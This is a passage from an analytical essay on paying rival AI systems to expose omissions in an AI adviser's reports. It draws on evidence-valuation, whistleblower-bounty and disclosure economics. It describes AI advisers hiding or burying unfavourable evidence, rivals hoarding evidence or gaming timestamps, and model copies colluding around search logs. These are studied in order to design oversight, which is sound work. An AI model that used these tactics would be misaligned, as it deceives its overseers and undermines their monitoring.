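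When the payoffs are uncertain, Guo and colleagues suggest comparing signals at every possible cutoff. If one signal is worth at least as much as another at every cutoff, it is the better one whatever the payoffs. One of their five models for reading X-rays beat the other four on this test. Two signals may each be better at some cutoffs, in which case the test doesn't rank them. Even when it does, the overseer would still have to decide how much to pay for each rank.

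### Noticing what is missing

To value a claim properly, the overseer also has to notice what the rival left out, such as the repeat load test that passed. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of this skill. They gave 14 language models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The best model averaged 71.2 out of 100 on a score that penalises both missed lines and false alarms. When the documents were sets of changes to computer code, no model scored above 40.

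The three models also tested on inserted lines did far better at finding those than at finding missing lines. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved scores by 35.7% on average. The researchers suspect that a missing line is hard to find because it leaves nothing in the text for the model to attend to.

*Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper on making AI evaluations reproducible, re-ran the benchmark and got many false alarms on code changes. With a prompt written for code, the model listed an average of 13.1 lines as missing when only 3.8 were. The error counts imply that it found nearly every missing line but listed about nine others that were not missing. With a more generic prompt, it listed an average of 26.1 lines.

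In AbsenceBench, a model compares a document with a near-complete copy, whereas an overseer compares a long record with a short report that has to leave most of it out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied a task closer to the overseer's, in which an AI judge checks a clinical note against the transcript of a medical consultation. They built 500 pairs, each made up of an accurate note and a copy with one error. Across eight designs, the judge told the two apart 79–94% of the time when the error was added or altered content, but only 50–63% of the time (guessing would give 50%) when it was a missing fact.

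The judges improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. The version that caught the most omissions flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the accurate notes. The lead author works for Composo, which runs automated checks of this kind. The eight original judges ran without step-by-step reasoning, so stronger settings might narrow the gap.

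In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern. Models reviewing answer keys spotted wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can challenge an answer that is on the page, but she more or less has to write the key again to find a missing one.

These findings support hiring a rival. Once the rival names the failed load test, the overseer only has to check whether the report mentions it, which is the kind of task models do well. But the findings also cast doubt on payment by decision value, because the overseer may not notice when the rival's own account is incomplete.

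### Cheaper substitutes

An overseer who can't estimate decision value reliably may do better with a cruder measure. Belief shift is the simplest, since it requires neither payoffs nor a provisional decision. It suits evidence that will inform many decisions with different cutoffs, such as a safety review that several teams will consult, but not evidence for a single decision with a known cutoff. It also doesn't reduce the problem of persuasion.

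A panel can rank claims by importance without agreeing on any probabilities, but it needs a shared standard. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of clinical details without written guidance, their agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two graders with a written rubric reached 0.66, but the pair of models and the set of items had also changed, so the rubric may not account for the whole increase. An independent clinician later applied the rubric and gave the same grade in 9 of 12 cases and was one grade away in the other three.

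Panels should therefore suit fields with established standards, such as medicine and auditing, better than unusual one-off decisions. They should judge complements, such as the load test and the backup fault, together. *OmitEHR* (2026) replaces the panel with a model trained on clinicians' past summaries. The model estimates the probability that a clinician would include each sentence's content in a summary. It takes little effort to apply to thousands of records, but it could give a rare fact a low score even when that fact was decisive.

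If the overseer is an AI system, its operator can run the decision many times with and without the evidence. Suppose the overseer approves the plan in 92 of 100 runs without the load test and the backup fault, and in 31 of 100 runs with them. The evidence lowers the approval rate by 61 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5. If approving the plan loses 20 on average given the new evidence, the evidence is worth about 12 (0.61 × 20).

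Re-running the decision shows what the overseer would have done, which is hard to establish with people. It doesn't show whether the new choice is better, so the operator still needs another source for the loss of 20. The operator should also shuffle the order of the items and use neutral wording, given the biases in the Information Bazaar. The method suits AI systems that make frequent decisions, each with a modest number of claims. Twenty items have over a million possible combinations, so the operator would have to test only the claims as filed or a sample of combinations.

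The overseer could also pay for each claim by a quick estimate, then correct the payment for a random sample of claims that she values fully. Suppose she samples one claim in 20, chosen after the rival has filed. For one claim, the quick estimate gives a payment of 12, but a full valuation would give 10. She pays 12 and, if the sample includes that claim, deducts 20 times the difference, or 40. The average payment is 12 − 40/20 = 10, so the rival gains nothing on average by inflating the quick estimate. If a full valuation costs 50, she spends an average of 2.5 per claim on full valuations.

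The rival would have to leave a deposit to cover the deductions. The full valuation also has to be reasonably accurate, because any bias in it carries over to every payment. Sampling suits an overseer who receives hundreds of modest claims a month. If she faces one large decision with a handful of claims, she might as well examine them all.

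## When the rival holds evidence back

A rival that finds the failed load test (item b) on Monday can file it that day or keep it for later. Holding evidence back because it will pay more later is called hoarding. Hoarding hurts the overseer even if she eventually sees everything, because she keeps following the original adviser's report in the meantime.

Suppose the company moves to the new payments system in ten weekly stages, each carrying a tenth of the plan's gain or loss. The overseer can stop before any stage, but she sees no results until after the tenth. Given all three omitted items, the plan's expected loss is 38.5, so each week the rival withholds them adds about 3.85 to her expected loss.

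### What the rival gains by waiting

A fixed bounty gives the rival little reason to wait. A bounty of 10 today will still be 10 next month, and in the meantime another rival might file the item or the original adviser might disclose it. The rival would gain by waiting only if it expected the overseer to raise the bounty.

A materiality threshold, by contrast, can reward the rival for holding evidence back. Suppose the overseer pays 10 for any claim that moves her probability that the plan is sound by at least 0.15. In the first week the rival finds the open fault in the backup software (item c), but filing it earns nothing because it moves her probability by only 0.133. In the second week the rival finds the complaint about slow transfers (item a), which moves her probability by another 0.095 and also earns nothing. If the rival had held back the backup fault until the second week and filed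 both items together, they would have moved her probability by 0.229 and earned 10.

The overseer can remove this particular reason to wait by keeping a running total. She records the backup fault when the rival reports it and pays the bounty once later claims bring the rival's total past the cutoff, so the rival loses nothing by filing early.

Payment by decision value also rewards the rival for waiting if the overseer prices each claim when it arrives. Ignoring the weekly stages, the total before applying the rival's share is 5.9 if the rival reveals the complaint first, then the load test, then the backup fault. The total is 20 if the rival reveals the load test first, then the backup fault, then the complaint, and 38.5 if it reveals all three at once.

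The rival loses nothing by filing early until it has enough evidence to change the overseer's mind. After that, further evidence against the plan is worth nothing to the rival unless it has held back some of what it found earlier. So the rival gains most from waiting when the overseer most needs its evidence.

### Pricing at the close

The overseer can remove this gain by pricing everything at a closing date and judging every choice on the final record, as Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's mechanism does. In the sum of the payments, every choice between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. The total before applying the rival's share is 38.5, whatever the order.

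This only makes a single rival indifferent to timing. The overseer can give it a reason to hurry by counting the stages that each claim prevents. Suppose the rival has a half share, already holds the complaint and the load test, and will find the backup fault in three weeks.

| What the rival does | Expected loss the overseer avoids | Rival's pay, priced on arrival | Rival's pay, priced at the close |
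|---|---|---|---|
| Files a and b now, and c in three weeks | 38.5 | 2.9 | 19.2 |
| Files all three in three weeks | 26.9 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

With pricing on arrival, the rival gains 10.5 by waiting, even though three of the ten stages go ahead. With pricing at the close, it loses 5.8. The overseer loses 11.5 from the delay in either case.

Pricing at the close still pays for evidence that only confirms the overseer's choice. Once the complaint and the load test are on the record, filing the backup fault raises the rival's pay from 2.9 to 19.2. The overseer can't avoid this extra payment by closing the record as soon as she changes her mind. The rival would then wait until it had all its evidence before changing her mind, so the closing date has to be fixed in advance.

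### Several rivals

Pricing at the close does not stop several rivals from waiting. If three rivals each hold one piece of evidence, the whole payment goes to the one whose claim changes the decision, so each would rather let another go first. All three may still be waiting when the company begins its first stage.

The standoff ends if somebody files the load test. The complaint and the backup fault are then substitutes, and their holders will race to file because whoever files second gets nothing.

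Economists and computer scientists have studied the same problem in prediction markets. In one common design, traders take turns changing a public forecast. Once the outcome is known, each trader earns the score of her forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. The payments cancel as they do when the overseer prices claims at the close.

Suppose Alice can trade both before and after Bob. By the end, both will have revealed what they know, so the total they share is fixed and Alice does best by leaving Bob as little as possible. Bob earns what his evidence adds to hers if she reveals hers first, and what his evidence is worth by itself if she doesn't. She therefore withholds her evidence when the two pieces are complements, because his would be worth more after hers, and reveals it immediately when they are substitutes, because his would be worth less.

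Chen and Waggoner (2017) proved in *Informational Substitutes* that, with any number of traders, every trader reveals her evidence as early as possible in every equilibrium if the evidence always loses value as more of it becomes known. If it always gains value, every trader waits as long as possible. Both results need fairly strict definitions of substitutes and complements, and much real evidence will fit neither.

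Whether two pieces of evidence are complements depends partly on how the overseer pays for them. In one of Chen and Waggoner's examples, an event is 90% likely and two independent tests are each right 80% of the time. Under the Brier score, the first result improves the expected score by 0.015 and the second by 0.019, so the two are complements. One bad result still leaves the event more likely than not, but two make it unlikely. Under the logarithmic score, the same results are worth 0.073 and 0.059, so they are substitutes.

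This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) proved that traders scored with the logarithmic rule reveal all their evidence immediately if it is independent given the truth, as the three omitted items are. So several rivals would have more reason to reveal evidence early if the overseer paid for improvements in her logarithmic score than if she paid by decision value. Payment by decision value gives especially little reason to reveal early when there is a single yes-or-no decision, because the first item is often worth nothing until the second arrives. But the overseer would again be paying for trivia that doesn't affect her choice if she used the logarithmic score. The theorem also assumes that traders are scored against the eventual outcome. An overseer who rejects the plan never sees that outcome, so she would have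 to score the rivals against her belief given the final record instead.

No payment formula can make all evidence substitutes. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) gives the example of an event that depends on whether two fair coins match. Alice sees one coin and Bob sees the other. Each still thinks the event is 50% likely, but together they could settle the question. Chen and Waggoner show that such evidence remains complementary under any decision or scoring rule. Company records can contain similar pairs, such as a list of numbered test results and a separate key matching the numbers to systems.

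The overseer can end the standoff by splitting the total at the close according to the rivals' Shapley values, because then none of them gains by letting another go first. She would still need to reduce payment for lateness to make them hurry.

### The SEC's whistleblower programme

The SEC combines its one-million-dollar threshold with a share. In cases that pass the threshold, it pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects.

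Both features can reward waiting, because a fraud often grows. A whistleblower who reports a fraud when it would bring sanctions of 900,000 dollars earns nothing. If the fraud grows until the sanctions reach 1.2 million dollars, and the SEC collects all of that, the award is between 120,000 and 360,000 dollars.

The SEC can counter this by reducing an award for unreasonable delay. When it doesn't expect the largest possible award to exceed $5 million, it normally presumes that the whistleblower should get the maximum of 30%, unless they delayed unreasonably. But the legal minimum is 10%, so a sole whistleblower can still earn more by waiting if the sanctions more than triple. For example, a prompt report that leads to $2 million in sanctions pays $600,000 at 30%, while a late one that leads to $8 million pays $800,000 at 10%.

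The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives some idea of how often this matters. The SEC awarded more than 60 million dollars to 48 people that year and reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay. Some people may have been waiting for a bigger award, but an employee may also delay because she fears losing her job, isn't sure that what she saw was illegal, or wants to give her employer a chance to fix the problem. The SEC encourages employees to give their employers that chance by sometimes paying more to people who report internally first. A cluster of reports soon after frauds become large enough to bring a million dollars in sanctions would be better evidence of strategic waiting.

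The same figures show that a threshold on payment does little to limit filing. The SEC received about 27,000 tips, about 12,000 of them from two people who had sent over 14,000 the year before. The SEC can permanently bar people who submit three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five claimants during the year.

Paying by decision value could likewise tempt the rival to wait until the stakes are higher. Suppose the rival finds the load test while the company is planning to use the new system in one small office. Revealing the test will earn far more once the company decides to use the system everywhere, so the rival may hold it back until then. To prevent this, the overseer would have to base the payment for an early claim on the larger mistake it averted, which means estimating what the company would have done next.

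### Rewarding the first report

Competition is the simplest way to prevent delay, since a rival that waits may lose its reward to somebody else. The US False Claims Act relies on such competition. It lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep up to 30% of the proceeds. Doyle (2021) explains in *Qui Tam* that while one of these suits is pending, nobody else can bring another over the same essential facts. Courts have said that this rule blocks copycat suits and encourages people to file quickly.

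How well this works depends on how much the rival expects to gain by waiting. Suppose it holds the complaint and the load test, and a search already under way has an even chance of finding the backup fault next week. With a half share priced on arrival, and ignoring the weekly stages, it can earn 2.9 now or an average of 11.1 by waiting. It will file now only if it estimates that the chance of someone else filing the complaint and the load test first within the week is above about 73%.

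AI rivals that read the same records will often find the same things, so the chance could be that high. Chen and colleagues note that when traders all share the same information, they race to use it first. Standoffs are more likely when each rival can see only part of the records.

A race to report first can invite collusion. Doyle quotes the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that offenders often got their friends to sue them first, because a verdict in that suit blocked all others. An original adviser could likewise get a friendly rival to quickly file a weak account of the load test, perhaps mentioning only that "one run was slow". To guard against this, the overseer should give the first rival priority only for the evidence it shows her, and pay later rivals for whatever they add.

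A rival in a hurry may also check less. Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2024), in *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards*, tested a related question on 400 students. In each round, a student chose to turn over between 5 and 15 of 15 face-down cards, then guessed whether most of the 15 were red or green. Students could turn over 100 cards in each block of rounds, so checking more cards per guess meant fewer guesses. They gained a point for each correct guess and lost one for each mistake. Some earned $1.50 per point. Others competed in groups of five, where the top scorer earned $2.50 per point, the bottom scorer $0.50 and the rest $1.50.

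When students learned how their peers had been playing or scoring, those who competed gathered less evidence than those who didn't, making about one more guess per block on an average of roughly 13. When students learned nothing about their peers, those who competed seemed to gather more evidence, making about one fewer guess per block, though this result was only weakly significant.

The experiment rewarded rank rather than speed, and turning over only five cards was the best strategy for a player who didn't mind risk. It therefore gives limited guidance about a race to expose omissions, but it suggests that the overseer should be careful about showing rivals what the others have filed. Keeping claims sealed until filing closes would also make it harder for a rival to wait for a particular item to appear.

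AI rivals could race to file first by fractions of a second, which would not help the overseer. *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (2020) mentions a market design that handles trades in frequent batches to make being first matter less. An overseer could treat all claims filed on the same day as simultaneous and divide the credit between them. A rival would then have time to look for a repeat of the load test before filing, but would still lose out by waiting a week.

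### Charging for delay

The overseer could instead reduce the payment as time passes. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) compares this with two other ways of getting forecasters to reveal what they know. If every forecaster receives the score of the final forecast, they are all honest, but they have no reason to hurry, and people who know nothing can get paid too. If each forecaster receives only the worst of his own scores, he will wait for the best moment, forecast once, and keep anything he learns later to himself.

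Reducing forecasters' scores over time works better. Ban shows that, under fairly mild conditions, a steep enough reduction makes forecasters reveal their evidence promptly, even where they would otherwise hold it back. The exception is when someone who knows the outcome and one piece of evidence could work out the other piece.

In his example, every signal is the true figure plus or minus the same unknown error, so anyone who sees two different signals can average them to get the true figure. An expert receives a signal on Sunday, the public receives one on Monday, and the expert receives another on Tuesday. If the expert reveals his signal on Sunday, the public has a 50% chance of working out the true figure on Monday. If he keeps quiet, he has a 75% chance of being able to announce it himself on Tuesday. The logarithmic score puts no limit on the reward for identifying the true figure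 exactly, so he is willing to wait.

Because the overseer's payoffs are limited, a steep enough reduction will always deter waiting, but it may have to be severe. For the rival that can earn 2.9 now or an average of 11.1 next week, it would have to be about 73% a week. That would also punish a rival that searched honestly for three weeks and filed the load test the day it found it. With pricing at the close, a single rival gains nothing by waiting, so 1% a week would be enough to break the tie.

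It is fairer to base the reduction on the time since the rival found the evidence. The SEC has to make a similar judgment when it decides whether a delay was unreasonable, and it may have to reconstruct when an employee understood what she was seeing. An overseer with a log of the rival's searches can look up when the rival opened the file.

### Timestamps and search logs

The date on the evidence also matters. Kolb and Zhou (2026), in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*, model a sender who wants to keep a receiver's belief high while the truth changes. At a random moment, the sender obtains one piece of hard evidence about the current state and chooses when, if ever, to show it.

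For a rival paid to discredit the plan, the favourable evidence is proof of a fault. Suppose engineers repair faults at a rate of 8% a week and new ones appear at a rate of 2% a week, so the system is faulty 20% of the time in the long run. Proof of a fault makes the overseer certain on the day of the test. Five weeks later, if she knows the test's date, her belief is:

0.20 + 0.80 × e^(−0.10 × 5) = 0.69

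If the test has no date and she assumes it is new, she will again be certain. The rival can therefore gain by saving a test and later presenting it as current. Kolb and Zhou find that without timestamps, a patient sender whose receiver starts out optimistic may stockpile favourable evidence, release it gradually, and only later start showing new evidence immediately. With timestamps, the sender always shows favourable evidence immediately but holds back unfavourable evidence until it is too old to lower the receiver's belief. The overseer could therefore hear about the passed repeat of the load test only when it hardly matters.

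Timestamps would not stop the rival from waiting for the backup fault. The sender in Kolb and Zhou's model has no competitors and only one piece of evidence, so it has nothing to combine. In the running example, the plan is either sound or flawed from the start, so old evidence is as informative as new evidence. The model also treats the date of the evidence as the date the sender obtained it, but a rival may find in September a test that was run in March. The overseer needs the March date to interpret the test and the September date to judge whether the rival delayed.

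Both dates are easier to get with an AI rival than with a human whistleblower, provided the overseer or someone she trusts runs the system, because the log can record every file the rival opens and every search it makes. However, if she starts reducing the payment when the rival opens a file, the rival may learn to leave promising files closed until it is ready to submit. It may also skip the search for a repeat test, because every hour of checking lowers its payment. She could let the rival register an item as soon as it opens the file and add context later, without reducing the payment for the time in between.

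She could also give the log to a fresh copy of the rival each evening and pay that copy for anything the first one had found but not registered. The first rival would then risk losing whatever it kept back. Or she could erase the rival's memory at the end of each day's run, so that it loses any evidence it hasn't filed. This would work badly with pricing on arrival, because the rival would have no reason to file the backup fault before it had found the load test, and the fault would be lost. With pricing at the close, the rival could file the fault today and leave it on the record for tomorrow's run to build on.

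These controls are weaker if another company runs the rival and hands over only finished claims. That company can search in private, keep its own notes and choose when to start the official log. Even on the overseer's own machines, copies of the same model might cooperate. The copy that runs in the evening might leave the withheld evidence alone so that both copies can earn more later.

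## What the original adviser chooses to disclose

Even a rival that finds nearly every omission may not make the original adviser disclose more. Suppose the adviser gains 10 if the overseer approves the plan and nothing if she rejects it. If it discloses the failed load test (item b) and the open fault in the backup software (item c), she rejects the plan. If it hides both, and the rival finds and files both nine times in ten, the adviser still has a one-in-ten chance of approval, worth 1 on average. The adviser loses nothing by hiding them, because if the rival exposes them, the overseer rejects the plan just as she would have if the adviser had disclosed them.

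Paying the rival therefore does little to improve the adviser's own disclosures unless the adviser also loses something when exposed. In this example, a penalty of just over 1.1 would make disclosure the better choice. The penalty would have to exceed 10 if the rival succeeded only half the time, and 40 if it succeeded one time in five.

The overseer could penalize the adviser by withholding part of its fee or taking her next question to another system. A bonus for a clean record would have much the same effect. An AI adviser will respond only if it knows about the penalty and has learned to avoid penalties, or if its developer retrains it. The penalty is probably easiest to apply in training, where the developer can subtract it from the reward.

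The overseer's suspicion also penalizes omissions, but mainly small ones. If the adviser discloses only the backup fault, she still approves the plan. If it hides the fault and the rival exposes it, she may wonder what else is missing, and if that doubt more than doubles the odds of a flaw, she rejects the plan. So the adviser may do better to disclose the fault. It has no such reason to disclose both the fault and the load test, since she would reject the plan either way.

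### When a second adviser brings out more evidence

Kartik and colleagues give the closest formal model of how one adviser's disclosures respond to another's. In it, two advisers may each have hard evidence, and each wants to push the decision maker's belief as far as possible in one direction. Their evidence is independent given the truth.

An adviser may also face a disclosure cost, which is what it loses by showing evidence, such as the work of preparing it or the commercial secrets it gives away. It may face a concealment cost too, which is what it loses by hiding evidence. Kartik and colleagues mention that US regulators fined Honda $70 million in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. If an adviser faces both costs, only the difference between them matters.

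Each adviser follows a threshold strategy. It shows any evidence that is favourable enough to its side and hides the rest. At the threshold, it gains equally from showing its evidence and from staying silent. The effect of a second adviser depends on which cost is larger:

- With no cost either way, the first adviser's threshold stays where it was.
- With a concealment cost, the first adviser discloses more, and the two advisers' disclosures reinforce each other.
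- With a disclosure cost, the first adviser discloses less, and the decision maker can end up worse off than with one adviser.

What an adviser discloses depends on what it expects to happen if it stays silent. People generally expect further evidence to move others towards their own view. An adviser more pessimistic than the overseer therefore expects a second source to lower her belief, and a more optimistic one expects it to raise it.

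Suppose silence leaves the overseer 60% sure that the plan is sound. The second source is a test that passes 80% of sound plans and 20% of flawed ones. A pass would raise her belief to 0.857 and a failure would lower it to 0.273. If the adviser's own evidence gives the plan a 0.50 chance of being sound, the adviser expects a pass half the time and therefore expects her belief to average 0.565. The table shows three advisers that would be indifferent between speaking and silence if there were no second source. Each one's payoff is the overseer's average belief minus any cost.

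| Cost to the adviser | Adviser's own belief | Payoff from showing evidence | Payoff from silence, no second source | Payoff from silence, second source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 for concealing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.465 |
| 0.10 for showing | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.635 |

If neither disclosing nor concealing has a cost, the adviser at the threshold between them agrees with the overseer's view after silence, so it expects the test to leave her view unchanged on average. If concealing has a cost, the adviser at the threshold pays it only if silence leaves the overseer more optimistic than the adviser is. It expects the test to correct her, so adding the test makes it prefer to disclose. If disclosing has a cost, the adviser at the threshold is more optimistic than the overseer is after silence. It expects the test to raise her estimate without its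 having to pay for disclosure, so adding the test makes it stay silent.

An overseer who penalises exposed omissions creates a concealment cost, which is the favourable case. But an AI adviser may also have a disclosure cost if its developer trained it to write short, confident reports, because every awkward item it discloses makes the report longer and less confident. If the penalty is small, disclosure might still cost the adviser more than concealment.

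When disclosure is costly, even adding an adviser with opposite interests can do harm. In one example from Kartik and colleagues, the decision maker starts with an estimate of 50% and loses the square of the gap between her final estimate and the truth. Each adviser has evidence 80% of the time. Three times in ten that evidence is conclusive, and otherwise it moves her estimate to 30% or 70%. Showing any evidence costs an adviser 0.36. A single adviser shows both its conclusive and its weaker favourable evidence, and her average loss is 0.1864. With two opposed advisers, each shows only conclusive evidence, and her loss rises slightly to 0.19. If disclosure costs 0.38 instead, her loss with two advisers can return to 0.1864, because one discloses nothing and the other shows its weaker evidence again.

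These results assume that both advisers report at the same time, but the main ones still hold when the second reports after hearing the first, as a rival does. With a concealment cost, a better-informed second adviser still makes the first disclose more, and the decision maker is always better off than with the first adviser alone.

### When both read the same records

A more serious problem is that the original adviser and the rival often read the same files, so their evidence is not independent. Kartik and colleagues study the extreme case where both advisers, if informed, hold exactly the same evidence. If their interests are opposed and there is no cost of either kind, each adviser discloses strictly less than it would alone.

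The boat example shows why. The seller's silence lowered the buyer's estimate from 0.70 to 0.60, because he might be hiding a bad survey. Now suppose an opponent of the sale has an independent 50% chance of having seen any survey that exists. He would report a bad survey and keep quiet about a good one. If both men stay silent, the buyer also has to allow for the opponent hiding a good survey, which brings her estimate back to 0.70.

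A seller with an unusual, lukewarm survey that would put the buyer's estimate at 0.65 would have shown it when silence left her estimate at 0.60. Now he hides it, because her estimate will be 0.70 if nobody reveals the survey and 0.65 if the rival does, the same as if he had shown it himself.

This happens only because the second man hides good news. If he handed over everything he found, good or bad, her estimate after both stayed silent would be 0.60, and the seller would show the lukewarm survey. An overseer therefore has another reason to make sure a rival gains nothing by leaving out the passed repeat of the load test.

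A penalty for concealment has the opposite effect, and Kartik and colleagues find that the combined effect on disclosure is ambiguous when the advisers share the same evidence. The results with costs also depend on the adviser valuing each point of change in the overseer's belief equally, and they reverse for some other preferences. An adviser that cares only whether the overseer approves the plan gains nothing from most changes in her belief, so the model is at best a rough guide to its behaviour.

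### Penalties in proportion to harm

Making the penalty for an omission proportional to the harm it caused can reduce disclosure. In *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, Dye (2017) studied a seller who may privately hold an estimate of an asset's value. If a later investigation finds that the seller withheld the estimate, the seller pays the buyer a multiple of the amount the buyer overpaid. Dye found that raising that multiple, or the chance of detection, makes the seller disclose less often.

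An earlier draft, Dye (2015), *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, gives the steps. Write q for the chance of detection and β for the multiple. A seller who withholds bad news gains the overpayment and expects to pay back qβ times the same amount, so

expected gain from withholding = overpayment × (1 − qβ)

If qβ is less than 1, damages reduce the seller's profit from hiding bad news, but on average he still gains whenever the buyer overpays. For example, a seller who overcharges by 100, has a one-in-four chance of being caught and would then pay 200 in damages can expect to keep 50.

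They also affect the buyers. A buyer who expects compensation if the seller turns out to have hidden something will pay more for an asset that comes with no disclosure. The higher price for silence tempts more sellers to stay silent. Take a seller who has an estimate half the time, with normally distributed values. Solving Dye's equation gives these results:

| Expected damages as a share of the overpayment (qβ) | Chance that a seller with an estimate withholds it |
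|---|---|
| 0 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 44% |
| 0.9 | 48% |

An overseer could make the same mistake if she approved plans more readily because she expected compensation for anything hidden from her. She could avoid this by having the compensation paid to someone else. But a proportional penalty would still not change this seller's choice unless the multiple exceeded 1/q, where q is the probability of detection. If detection happens one time in four, the multiple must exceed 4.

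A flat penalty outweighs a small gain from hiding bad news even when detection is fairly unlikely, so the adviser discloses mildly bad news first and the worst news last. In *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, Dye (2013) includes flat legal costs alongside damages in a model of companies and their shareholders, and finds that raising the flat costs always makes companies withhold less.

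That model also has a materiality threshold, below which a company owes nothing for what it withheld. Raising a very low threshold makes companies disclose less, because they can now hide some things safely. But when the threshold is already high, investors know that companies can hide a great deal without penalty. Raising it further leads them to mark down the shares of any company that stays silent, so more companies find it worthwhile to disclose. An overseer who raised her threshold could hope for this increase in disclosure only if she also grew more suspicious of silence.

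Penalties for omissions can also discourage the disclosure of good news. In *No news is good news*, Marinovic and Varas (2016) study managers who can be sued for hiding bad news. The threat makes managers disclose bad news early, but investors then take silence as a favourable sign, so managers disclose less good news to save the cost of disclosure. An original adviser who faces a heavy penalty for hiding problems might likewise stop reporting the tests that a system passed. The overseer would then lose evidence that she could have used against a rival's one-sided claim.

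In these models, a seller's gain equals the buyer's overpayment. But an AI adviser's gain from approval need not be related to the overseer's loss, so a penalty based on her loss could be far too small for one omission and far too large for another.

### A simple inspection game

In the models so far, the chance of detection is fixed, but a rival searches harder when it expects to find something. The following game is only an illustration and has one possible omission at a time. A search costs the rival k. If the adviser has hidden the item, the search finds it with probability q, and the rival earns the bounty B for finding it. The adviser gains 10 if it hides the item successfully and loses 30 if the rival exposes it.

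If the adviser omits the item with probability x, a search earns the rival xqB on average. When that is more than k, the rival always searches, and the adviser does better to stop omitting. When it is less than k, the rival never searches, and the adviser may as well omit every time. Neither side wants to change its behaviour only when the two are equal:

chance of omission = k / (qB)

With k = 1, q = 0.5 and B = 10, the adviser omits the item 20% of the time. The rival searches half the time, so an omission has a 25% chance of exposure. This makes the adviser indifferent between omitting and disclosing the item, since 0.75 × 10 equals 0.25 × 30.

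The bounty controls how often the adviser omits information, and the penalty controls how often the rival searches. If the overseer raises the penalty from 30 to 90, the adviser still omits information 20% of the time, but the rival now searches only 20% of the time. The overseer saves on searches and bounties but gets no more disclosure.

Now suppose there are two items the original adviser could omit, one worth 20 to the overseer and the other worth 5, and the rival searches for each separately. Expected harm in the table is the chance that the adviser omits an item times the item's value, before the rival finds anything.

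| Schedule | Bounties | Chance of omission | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bounty of 10 | 10 and 10 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 4 and 1 |
| Half the value | 10 and 2.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 4 and 4 |
| 10 above a threshold between the two | 10 and 0 | 0.2 and 1 | 4 and 5 |

With a materiality threshold, the rival never looks for the smaller item, so the adviser always hides it. Under proportional pay, the bounty is a share s of an item's value V, and the adviser omits the item with probability k/(qsV). The expected harm is that probability times V, or k/(qs), which is the same for both items.

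Equalizing the expected harm from each item doesn't necessarily minimize the total. The fixed bounty does best in the table because it pays four times as much for the small item as the half share does. For a fairer comparison, the overseer could pay 80% of the value, so that the two bounties add up to 20, as they do under the fixed schedule. She would then pay 16 and 4, and the expected harm would be 2.5 from each item, for a total of 5, the same as under the fixed bounty. Bounties of 13.3 and 6.7 would reduce the total to 4.5. In this game, then, pay should rise with value, but less than proportionally.

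Raising a bounty does not raise what she expects to pay. With a bounty of 10, she pays 0.5 on average, because the original adviser omits something 20% of the time, the rival searches half the time, and a search finds an existing omission half the time. If she doubles the bounty, the original adviser omits half as often, so the average is still 0.5. In the game, she could offer an enormous bounty and hardly ever pay it. Outside the game, a large bounty still encourages false claims and staged omissions.

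All of this fails if the original adviser loses nothing when exposed. The adviser then omits information every time, however large the bounty. With a bounty of 10, the rival always searches, and the overseer pays 5 on average, or 10 if she doubles the bounty. A small penalty isn't enough either. In this example, even a rival that always searches finds only half of the omissions, so the penalty has to exceed the 10 that the adviser gains by hiding.

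The adviser also has to adjust to the bounty. A model that its developer hasn't changed since last year may keep omitting items at the same rate, and then a larger bounty does cost the overseer more. The rival would also need some idea of an item's value before looking for it. In practice, one search of the records may turn up both an important omission and a minor one, so the bounty for the important one would pay for the search that finds both.

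### Burying evidence and cutting it up

An adviser can avoid penalties for omissions by disclosing everything. If the penalty for each exposed omission is 30 and the chance of exposure is 25%, the adviser saves 7.5 on average by listing an item it would otherwise have hidden. Adding a line to an appendix takes an AI system almost no work. Under a fixed bounty, even a trivial omission can earn the rival money and bring the adviser a penalty, so the adviser has a good reason to list every complaint and log entry it has seen.

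Burying evidence in a long report can serve an adviser that wants approval nearly as well as leaving it out. Suppose the report lists 200 items, and only three bear on the decision: the complaint about slow transfers (item a), the load test and the backup fault. An overseer who has time to read 20 items, chosen at random, has about a 2% chance of seeing the load test and at least one of the other two. Otherwise she approves the plan. The rival earns nothing for pointing to the load test on line 140, because the adviser disclosed it.

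The obvious remedy is to limit the length of the report and treat only what it contains as disclosed. But a short report has to leave things out, so the overseer can no longer penalise every omission. She needs a test of which omissions matter, and the adviser will adapt what it discloses to that test too.

American patent law provides a partial test of whether a higher standard reduces this kind of flooding. Applicants must tell the patent office about information they know of that might count against their claims. If a court finds that they deliberately withheld something material, it can make the whole patent unenforceable. Listing another document is a small burden compared with that risk, so applicants often listed many marginal ones. Partly for this reason, the federal appeals court for patent cases raised the standard in Therasense v. Becton, Dickinson (2011). A withheld document now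 normally counts as material only if the patent office would have refused a claim had it known of it. This standard is close to the decision test for a materiality threshold.

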